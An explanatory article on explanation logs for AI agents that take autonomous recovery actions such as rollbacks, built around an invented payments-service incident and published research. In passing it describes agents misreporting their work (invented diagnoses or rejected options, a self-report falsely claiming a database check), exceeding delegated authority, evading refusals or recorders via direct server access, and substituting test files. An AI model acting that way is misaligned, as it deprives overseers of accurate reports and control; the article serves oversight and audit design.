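# Explanation logs for autonomous recovery actions by AI agents

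## What autonomous recovery actions are and why they need explaining

An explanation log is a record of the steps an AI agent took on its own initiative to deal with an error. Each entry gives a readable justification for one step and links to the supporting evidence. Agents now restart services, roll back software releases and work around blocked tasks, in some settings without asking anyone first. An engineer or auditor later has to work out what happened and whether to let the agent do it again.

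### Terms

An agent is a language model or other decision-making program that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal. Its tools may be functions it calls or a computer's mouse and keyboard. After each action, it receives an observation, such as a screenshot or an error message, and uses it to choose the next action. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write this choice as *a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *g*, τ≤ₜ), meaning that the next action comes from the agent's policy π, given the goal *g* and the whole trace τ up to step *t*.

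The trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls and results. A self-report is the agent's own written account of what it did and why. The software around the agent writes the trace, so it is stronger evidence than anything the agent writes about itself. Duan and colleagues also count the model's recorded reasoning as part of the trace, where the source data preserved it, but that text comes from the model and deserves more caution than a tool's response.

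In the same study, an error is an incorrect system state that may lead to a failure. A recovery action is a step an agent takes on its own initiative to undo or work around an error or fault. Examples include retrying a request by another route and rolling a system back to an earlier version. Recovery actions are the main kind of intervention, which here means any self-initiated action that changes the course of a task or the state of a running system. Duan and colleagues use "intervention" in nearly the opposite sense, for help from outside the agent.

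### From self-adaptive software to language-model agents

The idea of software that repairs itself predates language models. In October 2001, IBM warned that computer systems were growing too complex for the people who ran them. As a solution, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that systems manage themselves under goals set by administrators. A manager program would monitor each component, analyse the readings, plan a change and execute it, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. This design became known by its initials, MAPE-K.

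Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version, before the fault has been diagnosed. A diagnostic program then reads the log files, infers which of the three modules caused the problem, and sends a ticket to a developer. The ticket is an early example of something like an explanation log. Kephart and Chess also allowed for repairs with no diagnosis, such as a component switching to another supplier when its current one performs badly.

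Most earlier deep-learning tools for repair in IT operations only sorted incidents or recommended a solution, and did not carry out the repair themselves, according to a review of 183 papers on language models in the field (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Language models can do more because they can read unstructured logs, write scripts and call other tools. The survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places them in the MAPE-K loop as analysers and planners, and also describes using them to explain logs, code and decision models to the people who supervise the system. The same model may therefore both take an action and write the explanation of it.

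Commercial products already combine the two. Microsoft's *Run Modes* page describes an autonomous mode, in which its operations agent acts immediately and reports what it did, and a review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* page contrasts the agent with a script, which runs the same action whatever the context. The agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart one time and extra capacity another, depending on what it found. This variation is a large part of why the agent's actions need explaining. An engineer can find out why a script restarted a server by reading the script, but to understand why an agent did so, the engineer needs to know what the agent had read before it acted and how it interpreted that information.

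Operators differ in how much freedom they give these systems. Anthropic uses its model Claude as first responder to failures in its own build and deployment pipeline. *Claude on call*, the company's account of its own product, recounts a case in which an engineer asked Claude why about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced the loss to a feature switched on that morning. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports a more guarded view from an engineer at the games company Krafton, who spoke at a conference in June 2026. He said AI can still misjudge an incident and take a critical step that is hard to reverse, so his team uses it only to assist people. Microsoft's *Run modes* guidance also assigns production incidents to review mode, and advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks before letting it act alone on any type of incident.

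### The recovery loop

MAPE-K has four functions, but incident response in practice has more, because somebody also has to rank the alerts, authorise the repair and check that it worked. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. The paper presents a design based on existing products and research, with a small proof of concept, and reports no results from a long deployment. It is still useful for identifying where evidence arises. The right-hand column below extends the paper's account of what to store.

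| Stage | What happens | What it could leave in a log |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor or test raises a signal | The reading, the threshold and the time |
| Triage | Software or a person groups related alerts, classifies them and ranks them | The grouped alerts, the severity and the services at risk |
| Diagnose | The agent looks for the root cause | The hypothesis, the queries behind it and their results |
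| Plan | The agent selects a candidate remedy | The chosen action and the options it passed over |
| Approve | A policy decides whether a person must confirm | The rule that applied and the name of any approver |
| Remediate | The system carries out the action | The exact command, its time and its result |
| Verify | The agent checks that the system has recovered | The checks, the new readings and who or what confirmed them |
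| Learn | The system stores the episode for future use | The final resolution and any later correction |

One of the paper's worked examples fills every row. A data supplier renames a column from `customer_id` to `cust_id`, and a validation check fails. The triage agent finds fourteen data models and two dashboards at risk. The diagnosis agent compares the new layout with the one from the last successful run, finds the renamed column and retrieves a similar incident from four months earlier. The planning agent then proposes a patch, one engineer approves it, and the system reloads the affected data. A verification agent repeats the failed check before the episode is stored. Anyone reading the record later could follow the reasoning from the alert to the repair.

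In a second example, a scheduled task hangs after its machine shuts down. The agent finds three identical incidents in the history, all of which engineers resolved by rerunning the task, and does the same. Policy approves the retry automatically, so the only human involvement is reading a notification afterwards. Eshun and colleagues add that once a fault has recurred often enough, a fixed rule can handle it without a language model. The accurate entry under "diagnose" is then the name of the rule that matched.

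Whether the agent needs approval depends on how much damage a mistake could do. The paper's sample policy lets the agent retry a task up to five times a day per pipeline without asking. A rollback counts as medium risk and needs one person's consent, and a change to a database's structure is always left to a human. The paper recommends recording every decision in the audit trail, including the automatic ones.

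Diagnosis and verification are the stages most likely to mislead a later reader. Eshun and colleagues warn that a language model will write a fluent account of the root cause whether or not the evidence supports it. A system can also recover for a reason unrelated to the repair. The researchers therefore label each stored episode according to whether software alone verified the recovery or a person confirmed it, so that a coincidental recovery is not mistaken for a proven remedy in a later diagnosis.

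### Recoveries without a stated diagnosis

In an idealized recovery loop, the agent notices an error, works out its cause and then acts. Duan and colleagues tested how often the first step is visible. Their dataset, ReInBench, published in October 2026, contains 1,259 agent traces from web browsing, document and spreadsheet editing, and tasks that span several applications. The agent resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors in these traces, just over half, without outside help.

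For each event, the researchers marked where the error began, where the agent recognised it and where it recovered, if the trace showed those points. The trace showed where the agent recognised the error in 553 of the 725 recoveries, but not in the other 172. In one of the 553, an agent searching for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It recognised the problem one step after typing, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

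The paper also describes how the other kind can happen. Suppose an agent has established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but it keeps switching between the two pages without learning anything new. Eventually it picks the qualifying product. That ends the loop and removes the error, but the agent never identified the switching as a mistake.

Nearly a quarter of the recoveries contained no identifiable diagnosis that a log could record. The share with no diagnosis in words is probably higher, because the researchers counted targeted corrective behaviour as recognition even when the agent wrote nothing about the error. If a log form requires a cause for every entry, a language model filling it in will probably supply one, and in these cases it would be writing the diagnosis after the fact. An entry reading "no diagnosis recorded" would be more accurate.

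The counts have limits. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked them all, but the researchers could see the models' answers, which may have swayed them. Some recognition points may seem to be missing only because the traces from the web-only tasks had no screenshots. The tasks were also all office and browser work, and an agent that runs servers under a procedure with a compulsory diagnosis stage might leave a more complete record.

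Of the four models studied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors on the desktop and browser tasks, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. GPT-5 recovered from 32.8%, but on a different set of web tasks, so its rate can't be ranked with the others. The two Claude models differed by about 20 points, and the gap persisted when the researchers compared them on the same tasks. This suggests that such figures become outdated quickly, and the newer models that now exist may well have different rates.

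Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on the web tasks, although the longest took 78. A person watching live would have little time to ask the agent what it was doing, and would have to rely mostly on the written record. Agents could also recover from an error and still fail the task. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none.

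### A running example

The following incident is invented. It concerns a payments service and an agent with authority to roll back releases.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:06 | Version 41 of the service goes live |
| 02:14 | The error rate reaches 6% |
| 02:14–02:19 | The agent reads the metrics and the deployment history |
| 02:19 | The agent rolls the service back to version 40 |
| 02:22 | Another process raises the database connection limit |
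| 02:27 | The error rate falls to 0.3% |
| Afterwards | The agent reports that the rollback fixed the fault |

The agent never queried the database, but its report may still be correct, because version 41 may have contained a bug that the rollback removed. The service may equally have run out of database connections, in which case the new connection limit set at 02:22 fixed the problem. Or version 41 may have opened more connections than the old limit allowed, so that either change would have been enough. The error rate fell eight minutes after the rollback and five minutes after the new limit, and the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

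Someone who reads the log the next morning may want to know what the agent did, what caused its decision, or whether the decision was right. Each question requires different evidence.

The trace records what the agent did. The tool calls show a rollback at 02:19 and the readings that came before it, but no database query. If the agent claimed in its self-report that it had checked the database, a reader could compare the claim with the trace and see that it was false.

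The cause of the decision is harder to recover. In the notation of Duan and colleagues, the action depends on the goal, the trace so far and the policy π. The trace shows what information the model had, but not which item led to the choice, because that happened inside π. The agent may have chosen a rollback because the release preceded the errors by eight minutes, or it may have been following instructions that list rollback first and would have done the same whatever the deployment history contained. A self-report can agree with the trace on every point and still give the wrong reason, which is why researchers test the two kinds of faithfulness separately.

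Checking whether the agent was right requires evidence from outside its own trace, such as the database's change history or a trial of version 41 under the new connection limit. It also requires judging the decision to roll back separately from the claim that the rollback fixed the fault. Reversing a release that went live eight minutes before the errors appeared could be a sensible first move at 02:19, even if the connection limit turns out to have been the whole problem. But the agent had not gathered the evidence to support its claim about the fix. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that Claude is very good at reading logs but still struggles to tell causation from correlation when it looks for a root cause. If the agent's claim is wrong, developers may spend the next day hunting for a nonexistent bug in version 41. If the system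 also stores the episode as a successful precedent, the agent may roll back again the next time connections run short, and the errors may continue if no other process raises the limit, as one did three minutes after this rollback.

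## What a useful justification contains

Suppose the agent in the payments incident logs its rollback in one line:

> 02:19 Rolled payments service back to version 40. Errors fixed.

An engineer reading this line learns which command ran and that the agent considered the problem resolved, but not why the agent suspected version 41, whether it had permission to act, or whether it had looked at the database.

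In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the agent reached it. Entries in an explanation log also state why the agent acted. The nine fields below combine items from several proposals.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Trigger | What made the agent act, and when? |
| Evidence consulted | What had the agent read by then, and what had it not read? |
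| Diagnosis and confidence | What did the agent think was wrong, and how sure was it? |
| Rejected options | Why this action and not another? |
| Authority | Who or what permitted the action? |
| Expected effect | What should change, by how much and by when? |
| Reversibility | How can someone undo the action, and what would stay damaged? |
| Verification | Which check showed that the service had recovered? |
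| Remaining unknowns | What could still prove the agent wrong? |

### Trigger, evidence and diagnosis

The trigger is the signal that started the agent's work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a record format from Oracle whose first file holds the ticket that started an investigation, its severity, and the versions of the agent, model and prompt. For the payments service, the trigger is the 6% error rate at 02:14, but the entry also needs the alarm threshold and the normal error rate. Without them, a reader can't tell a serious fault from an oversensitive alarm.

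The evidence field should let a reader find the original readings. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an item of evidence as ⟨*id*, *source*, *span*, *desc*⟩: an identifier, the tool output it came from, the relevant stretch of that output, and a description in words. The entry should also list what the agent did not check. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recommends representing missing observations explicitly, because otherwise the most closely monitored parts of a system look the most suspicious. The payments agent read the service's metrics and its deployment history, where a recent release was bound to stand out. If the entry omits "database not queried", a reader may assume that the agent checked the database and found nothing.

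A diagnosis is an inference from the evidence, so it needs its own field. Bi and colleagues built a diagnostic system that keeps several hypotheses open and breaks each one into claims that evidence could support or contradict. Specialist agents assess the claims, and a coordinating agent ranks each hypothesis *h* by

Score(*h*) = Σ (Sup(*c*, *h*) − Con(*c*, *h*)),

where the sum runs over the claims *c* attached to *h*, and Sup and Con are the supporting and contradicting assessments so far. In the payments incident, "version 41 contains a bug" might score 1, because the errors began after the release. "The database ran out of connections" would score 0, because nobody had tested it. The bug leads only for want of a database query.

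Bi and colleagues caution that the score isn't a calibrated probability, so their system also tracks what share of the claims the agents have assessed and which distinguishing evidence is missing. It closes a case as `resolved`, `provisionally_resolved`, `need_more_evidence` or `stalled`. The payments diagnosis would fall under `need_more_evidence` because an obvious check was still available.

The researchers compared the system with a version that lacked the justification features on 66 real incidents. With those features, the score for the final answer rose from 51.0 to 57.7 and the score for the diagnostic process rose from 44.0 to 50.5, but the number of cases brought to a conclusion fell from 65 to 62. The process score probably favours a system designed to export this kind of record, so the improvement in final answers is the more interesting result. The average investigation also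 took 457 seconds instead of 316 and used about 40% more text.

Miller concludes from psychological research that people find probabilities less satisfying than causes, so an entry that says "70% confident" helps a reader little unless it also gives the reason. Confidence figures are more useful across many entries. Vispute and Kadam propose comparing agents' stated confidence with experts' later verdicts, which would show whether an agent that reports 70% is right about 70% of the time.

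### Why this action and not another

Miller's review finds that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected, even if they don't mention the alternative. Philosophers call the event the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil".

The foil determines what counts as a good answer. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) draws the same lesson from the philosopher Peter Lipton, that the answer has to cite a difference between the two cases.

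Many log entries fail this test. "The error rate reached 6%" explains why the payments agent acted, but it would explain a restart equally well. The recent release explains why the agent chose a rollback over a restart, which would have left version 41 running. Neither reason explains why the agent acted at 02:19 instead of querying the database first, which an engineer might well ask.

People usually ask such questions when something surprises them, and the writer of a log entry can't know what will surprise a later reader. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that when a system proposes a plan, the foil is commonly another plan that the user expected. The rejected options should therefore include the actions a competent engineer would have considered. Waiting and calling a person almost always belong on the list because they are nearly always available.

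Some philosophers doubt that all explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can already handle contrastive questions. Miller also reports the view that some questions don't compare what happened with an alternative, and that answering them requires an unbroken causal chain. An auditor reconstructing an incident minute by minute may be asking that kind of question, and would need the trace. The rejected options are still worth recording, because explaining why the agent chose one option over another takes fewer facts than listing every cause.

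The trace doesn't show why the agent preferred one action to another, so the agent has to report its own reasons. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that it may invent a coherent story afterwards. A language model asked for three rejected options will usually produce three, even if it considered fewer, just as it will supply a diagnosis when a form requires one. The entry should cite the step in the trace that ruled out each option, or read "no alternatives considered" if the agent compared none.

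### Authority, capability and evidence

An agent may be able to roll back a release without being allowed to, and it may be allowed to without anyone having tested whether it does so well. Zhao and colleagues organise their survey around this distinction. Capability is what a system can do. Authority is the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, on the following scale:

| Level | What the system does |
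|---|---|
| L0 | Scores or ranks data that people supply |
| L1 | Retrieves information, explains and recommends |
| L2 | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing |
| L3 | Carries out a limited action that a person has approved |
| L4 | Investigates and carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance |

The survey grades evidence separately. E0 is an untested concept, E1 a benchmark result, E2 a test on past production incidents and E3 a deployment or user study. Only E4, a controlled comparison in live operation, establishes that outcomes improve.

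Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems and found 14 at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. The L4 systems were Nissist, which 20 on-call engineers tried on five incidents, and STRATUS, which its developers tested on interactive benchmarks. Neither had E4 evidence. The audit covers only systems with published evaluations, so it doesn't measure how much authority companies give their commercial agents.

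The authority field in a log entry shows only whether the agent was permitted to act, so it isn't evidence that the agent is good at the task. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests recording who delegated the action, which resources and people it covers, and when the authority expires. Vispute and Kadam's sample record traces authority from an automatic incident trigger through the payments reliability team to the agent, with the scope `monitoring:read:payments`. An agent with only that permission could read the payments metrics but would exceed its authority by rolling anything back. If the field is missing, a reviewer can't tell whether to correct a policy that was too permissive or an agent that ignored it.

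### Expected effect, reversibility and the cost of a wrong repair

A mistaken repair can do more harm than leaving a fault alone for a few minutes. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, build this asymmetry into the decision to act. Their training reward is +1 for resolving an incident, 0 for partly resolving it or passing it to a person, and −κ for a repair that fails or makes matters worse. If an action either succeeds, with probability *p*, or fails, its expected reward is *p* − κ(1 − *p*). This exceeds the 0 for escalation only when

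*p* > κ / (1 + κ).

With κ = 1, the agent needs better than even odds. With κ = 5, it needs a probability above 83%.

The policy also screens every candidate action for three risks. Blast radius is an estimate of how much of the system the action would disturb. Irreversibility is one minus the predicted chance of successfully undoing the action. Uncertainty is the disagreement among five models that predict the outcome. The policy rejects any action that exceeds even one risk limit, leaving those that satisfy **r**(*s*, *a*) ≤ **τ**(*s*), where **r** holds the three risks of action *a* in state *s* and **τ** holds their limits. It then selects the remaining action with the highest estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) and executes it only if that value also exceeds the estimated benefit of asking a person. If no actions remain, the policy escalates or waits.

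Separate limits on blast radius and reversibility help identify dangers that can't be seen from a success estimate alone. In one of the paper's examples, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98.

The paper's case study shows how such a comparison could appear in a log. A network fault had cut off part of a payment service, and a standard runbook, a list of prescribed repairs, favoured restarting it. The policy rejected the restart because its irreversibility was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. It drained the connections instead, with risks of 0.21, 0.12 and 0.31, and the incident ended in 52 seconds. A log entry with these figures would let a reader see that the restart exceeded the limit by only 0.04 and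 ask how the system set that limit.

Dai and colleagues tested the policy on a 41-service benchmark with injected faults. Its false repair rate was 11.2%, against 18.3% for the runbook, and its success rate was 78.6%, against 76.1%. The policy passed 36.5% of decisions to people, while the runbook passed on none, and incidents that people then resolved counted as successes. But extra human help doesn't explain the whole gain. When the researchers tuned competing methods to escalate about as often, the new policy still had the lowest false repair rate, at 11.4% against 13.8% for the next best.

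Even in the laboratory, the policy slightly exceeded its 10% target for false repairs, so a log entry such as "within the 10% risk budget" would describe the target rather than the policy's actual performance. The policy also chooses from a fixed list of 12 repairs, and the researchers say the method would have to be extended to roll back to a particular version.

An agent without such a model can still state the comparison in units its readers understand. Suppose the payments service handles 200 payments a minute and 6% of them fail, which is 12 a minute. If an engineer would need 30 minutes to fix the fault, 360 payments will fail if the agent waits. If it rolls back and that works within ten minutes, 120 will fail, which is 240 fewer. A rollback that doesn't work might interrupt 60 payments in addition to the 360. If *p* is the rollback's chance of success, rolling back loses fewer payments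 on average when 240*p* > 60(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 20%.

The result depends on how the rollback works. If it restarts every copy of the service at once and the database is already short of connections, the rush to reconnect could stop all payments for six minutes. A failed rollback would then lose 1,200 payments instead of 60, and the break-even chance of success would rise to 83%. An agent that is 70% confident should therefore roll back if a failure would lose 60 payments, but call an engineer if it would lose 1,200. Stating the break-even point also helps the reader judge the decision when the agent's confidence is badly calibrated. With 60 payments at risk, rolling back is still the better choice even if the true chance of success is only 30%.

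The expected effect needs a number and a deadline, such as "error rate below 1% by 02:29". Without this prediction, almost any later improvement could be counted as a success. The reversibility field should give the command that undoes the action and name anything the command can't restore. Otherwise, an engineer who disagrees with the agent may cause another problem while trying to undo the action.

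### Verification and remaining unknowns

A rollback command can finish without error while the service stays broken. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) therefore recommends recording the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery separately. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a release that slowly fills a server's memory. A restart may bring response times down for a while without fixing the fault. Recovery is complete only once the service meets its target again and the queues behind it have cleared.

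The check also has to test the claim being made. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) warns that a passing but irrelevant check proves nothing, and that a broken check doesn't show that the result is wrong. "Errors fixed" combines two claims, that the service recovered and that version 41 was at fault. The fall in the payments error rate to 0.3% is good evidence for the first but weak evidence for the second.

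The last field lists what the agent has not established and, where possible, a check that would resolve it. Even when a case stalls, Bi and colleagues' system records the leading hypothesis, the plausible alternatives, the conflicts in the evidence and the recommended next checks, so an engineer can start from there. If the field is blank, the next person is likely to assume the diagnosis is settled.

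### The Minimal Explanation Packet

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Minimal Explanation Packet, a standard six-part bundle of evidence for each agent decision.

| Component | Contents | For the payments rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Plan summary | Key decision points and rejected alternatives | Rollback chosen over a restart |
| Evidence references | Identifiers and hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the sources | The metrics and deployment history |
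| Tool traces | Inputs, outputs and errors | Each query, the rollback command and their results |
| Policy and fairness deltas | Safety rules triggered and disparities between groups | Any rule that restricted the rollback |
| Signatures and timestamps | Cryptographic proof of origin, with times | The agent's and operator's signatures |
| Resource estimates | Energy, carbon emissions and computing steps | The cost of the investigation |

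A program checks the packet before it releases the agent's decision. The signature must be valid, the hashes must match the traces, the plan must match the recorded steps closely enough, and any disparity between groups must stay below a set limit. If a check fails, the program flags the decision, notifies a person and rolls back.

This design suits recovery actions less well than it suits answering questions. The program can withhold an answer, but by the time the packet is complete, the agent may already have restarted the server. An automatic rollback would be another intervention that needs its own justification. An operator would have to split the packet and check the plan and the permission before the action runs.

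The packet documents provenance better than reasons. None of its six components is dedicated to confidence, expected effect or reversibility. The sample packet lists a rejected search tool but doesn't give the reason for rejecting it, which is needed to answer a contrastive question. Raza and colleagues propose the packet in a literature survey. They didn't build a reference implementation or run a user study, so nobody yet knows whether these six components are the right minimum. A later section covers relevant studies of how readers use explanations.

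### Different readers and the problem of length

The on-call operator reads the entry during or just after the incident and needs to know what the agent changed, whether the service is healthy now, what to check next and how to reverse the change.

A developer usually reads the log later, to look for the fault in the service or the agent. Raza and colleagues list full execution traces and failure analytics among a developer's needs. For the payments incident, that means every query and its result, the abandoned hypotheses, and the model and prompt versions, so that the developer can try to reproduce the decision.

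An outside auditor wants to know whether the agent stayed within its authority and whether the records are genuine. Raza and colleagues suggest signed packets that the auditor can verify and replay. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that a public account of the system should state who may challenge an action, who reviews the challenge and what remedy follows.

A record that serves all three will be long, and readers could reasonably object that nobody will read it. Miller's review supports this objection, since people typically want one or two causes and find complete explanations too demanding. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source body for the finance industry, adds that detailed logging generates enormous volumes of data and raises running costs.

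The usual remedy is a short summary in which each statement links to the detail behind it, so the operator can stop after the summary and the auditor can follow the links. Raza and colleagues similarly propose deriving different views from one underlying trace. FINOS matches the amount of detail to the stakes, in four tiers. The lowest keeps almost nothing beyond basic security logs. The second records enough to reconstruct what happened, the third adds reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call, and the highest adds full context and protection against tampering. FINOS recommends the highest tier for fully autonomous systems, which would include an agent that rolls back a payments service at night. Rerunning a failed report could reasonably need much less.

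A summary carries its own risk because its writer decides what to leave out. Miller observes that a convincing but less likely explanation may win trust better than the true cause, but a log is supposed to record the true cause. Requiring every summary to include the most important unknown, even when the repair appears to have worked, offers some protection.

### The payments rollback, justified

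The entry below uses the payment volumes from the earlier calculation and adds some invented details about thresholds and policy. It begins with the summary:

> At 02:19 the agent rolled the payments service back from version 41 to version 40 because 6% of payments were failing. The error rate was 0.3% at 02:27. The cause is unconfirmed because the agent did not check the database. The agent recommends checking the database's change history before looking for a bug in version 41. Redeploying version 41 would undo the rollback.

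The fields follow, with the supporting trace records in brackets. The agent writes the first seven before it acts and the last two afterwards.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Error rate of 6% at 02:14. Alarm threshold 2%, normal rate 0.3% (metrics query 1). |
| Evidence consulted | Service metrics from 01:30 to 02:19 (metrics queries 1–3). Deployment history, showing version 41 live at 02:06 (deployment query 1). Database not queried. |
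| Diagnosis and confidence | Probable bug in version 41, because errors appeared eight minutes after its release. Confidence 70%, the agent's own estimate. A database fault remains possible. |
| Rejected options | Restart: would leave version 41 running. Wait for an engineer: 12 payments a minute would keep failing. Query the database first: not considered. |
| Authority | Payments policy, rule 7: the agent may roll back a release less than one hour old without approval. Delegated by the payments on-call team. |
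| Expected effect | Error rate below 1% by 02:29. Success would save about 240 payments and failure would cost about 60, so the break-even chance is 20%. |
| Reversibility | Redeploying version 41 takes five minutes. The rollback replaces one copy of the service at a time, which limits the strain on the database. Customers must resubmit interrupted payments. |
| Verification | Error rate of 0.3% at 02:27 (metrics query 4). This confirms the recovery but not the diagnosis. |
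| Remaining unknowns | Whether version 41 caused the errors, and whether anything else changed after 02:19. Next checks: the database's change history, then a trial of version 41. |

The agent gathered no more evidence for this entry than for the one-line version, but an engineer who follows the first recommended check will find the new connection limit from 02:22 before anyone starts searching version 41 for a bug. The words "not considered" also point to a fault in the agent's procedure, since it had five minutes before it acted and could have queried the database in a few seconds.

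## Recording the evidence while the agent acts

The words "database not queried" in the payments entry are useful only if an engineer can check them against a complete list of the agent's queries. The software around the agent has to build that list as the agent works, because much of the evidence soon disappears. Monitoring systems replace detailed readings with averages, the model's provider may update the model, and the rollback shuts down the failing copies of version 41.

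In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that records all relevant data, including the internal state of the "ethical governor", the component that does the robot's ethical reasoning. An investigator could use the sequence of states before an accident to discover exactly why the robot made the wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for recording a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions.

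A language model has no such component for an investigator to read. Its internal state is a vast set of numbers that nobody can yet reliably translate into reasons. A recorder for an AI agent can instead keep all of the model's inputs and outputs.

### What to capture, and where

| Evidence | Where software can capture it | Why it is hard to rebuild later |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context given to the model | At the model call | The software may shorten or drop old messages between calls |
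| Model version and settings | In the request and the response | A provider can put a new version behind the same name |
| Tool calls, arguments and results | In the code that runs each tool | The same query returns different readings an hour later |
| The permission decision | At the policy check, before the tool runs | Administrators change rules and roles |
| System state before and after | Immediately before and after the tool runs | The action overwrites the earlier state |

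The model's context needs its own record because the model may not receive a tool's full result. Suppose a metrics query returns 500 lines and the software passes on only the first 200. If a warning about database connections was on line 340, someone reading the tool's log might conclude that the agent had seen the warning and ignored it.

The model that responds can also differ from the one requested, so OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the two. For example, the requested model might be recorded as `gpt-4` and the exact version that responded as `gpt-4-0613`. The conventions also include fields for settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

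When the policy check decides whether an action is permitted, it should store the rule, the rule's version, the facts it used and the verdict. For the one-hour limit in the payments policy, those facts are the release time of 02:06 and the request time of 02:19. The check should also record refusals, because an auditor will want to know whether the agent was refused and then found another way to do the same thing.

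The agent shouldn't record any of this evidence itself. If it misreads a failed command as a success, its own record will repeat the mistake. It may also leave out a query that it considers unimportant, or lose track of early steps once the software has shortened the agent's context.

Recording software can also miss actions. If the agent can open a command line and contact the servers directly, a recorder attached to the official rollback tool won't capture what the agent does there. One solution is to give the server passwords only to the recorded tool, so that every change has to go through it. The next section covers how to stop anyone, including the agent, from altering the records afterwards.

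### AgentRewind: a worked design

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that captures enough detail for an agent to return to an earlier point in its work and try again. The recorder is meant for recovery, but an auditor would need much of the same evidence.

AgentRewind creates one record for every model call and tool call the agent makes. To capture model calls from any part of the agent's code, it replaces the function that sends requests to the provider. To capture tool calls, it runs each tool through a wrapper that receives the tool's name and arguments.

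| | Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Messages, model settings and tool descriptions | Tool name and arguments |
| Output | The provider's response and the amount of text used | The returned value and any error |
| Added to both | Identifier, hash of the input, duration, and file versions before and after | The same |

AgentRewind tracks file versions with git, a program developers use to save successive versions of their code. It saves the agent's working folder once per call, in a store outside that folder. A reader can compare the versions before and after a command to see which tracked files changed, even if the command printed nothing.

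The recovery works as follows:

1. The agent asks for a list of earlier points and gives a reason for considering a return.
2. It chooses one of its earlier model calls and writes a note on what it has learned since.
3. AgentRewind stops the run and restores the files to their state at that point.
4. A new process rebuilds the agent's context from the stored responses and results, without calling the model or running the tools again.
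5. AgentRewind adds the note to the context, and the agent continues from there.

Each return starts a new log file that identifies the earlier run and the record where the two diverge. The log therefore keeps the abandoned attempt, although the agent's restored context contains only the note about it. If later asked to describe the whole run, the agent would have to rely on that note, whereas an auditor could read the original records.

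In one test, an agent had to repair an astronomy software library and generate a catalogue while preserving six deliberately malformed files. Without AgentRewind, it ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode and overwrote all six with valid files. It then made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it and met all ten requirements. Checking only the library's behaviour would have missed the substitution, but comparing the files with their earlier versions would have revealed it.

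Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of them with AgentRewind, 62.2% when it could only continue from its current state, and 78.0% when it started over with notes on its earlier failures. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 51.2%, 33.7% and 43.1% in the same three conditions, though AgentRewind's advantage over starting over was small enough to be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%.

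After each unsuccessful submission in the main test, a checking program reported which requirement the agent had failed. Live incidents rarely come with such a checker, so the gains there could be smaller.

A version that restored the agent's context but not the files completed only 43.9% of tasks, fewer than the agent that couldn't go back at all. This was probably because the agent's messages described files that had since changed. An auditor could make a similar mistake if the stored context and the stored system state came from different moments.

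Connecting the rewind functions to each agent framework took 150 to 300 lines of code. The researchers don't report how much storage the records used or how much keeping them slowed the agent, so an operator would have to measure both.

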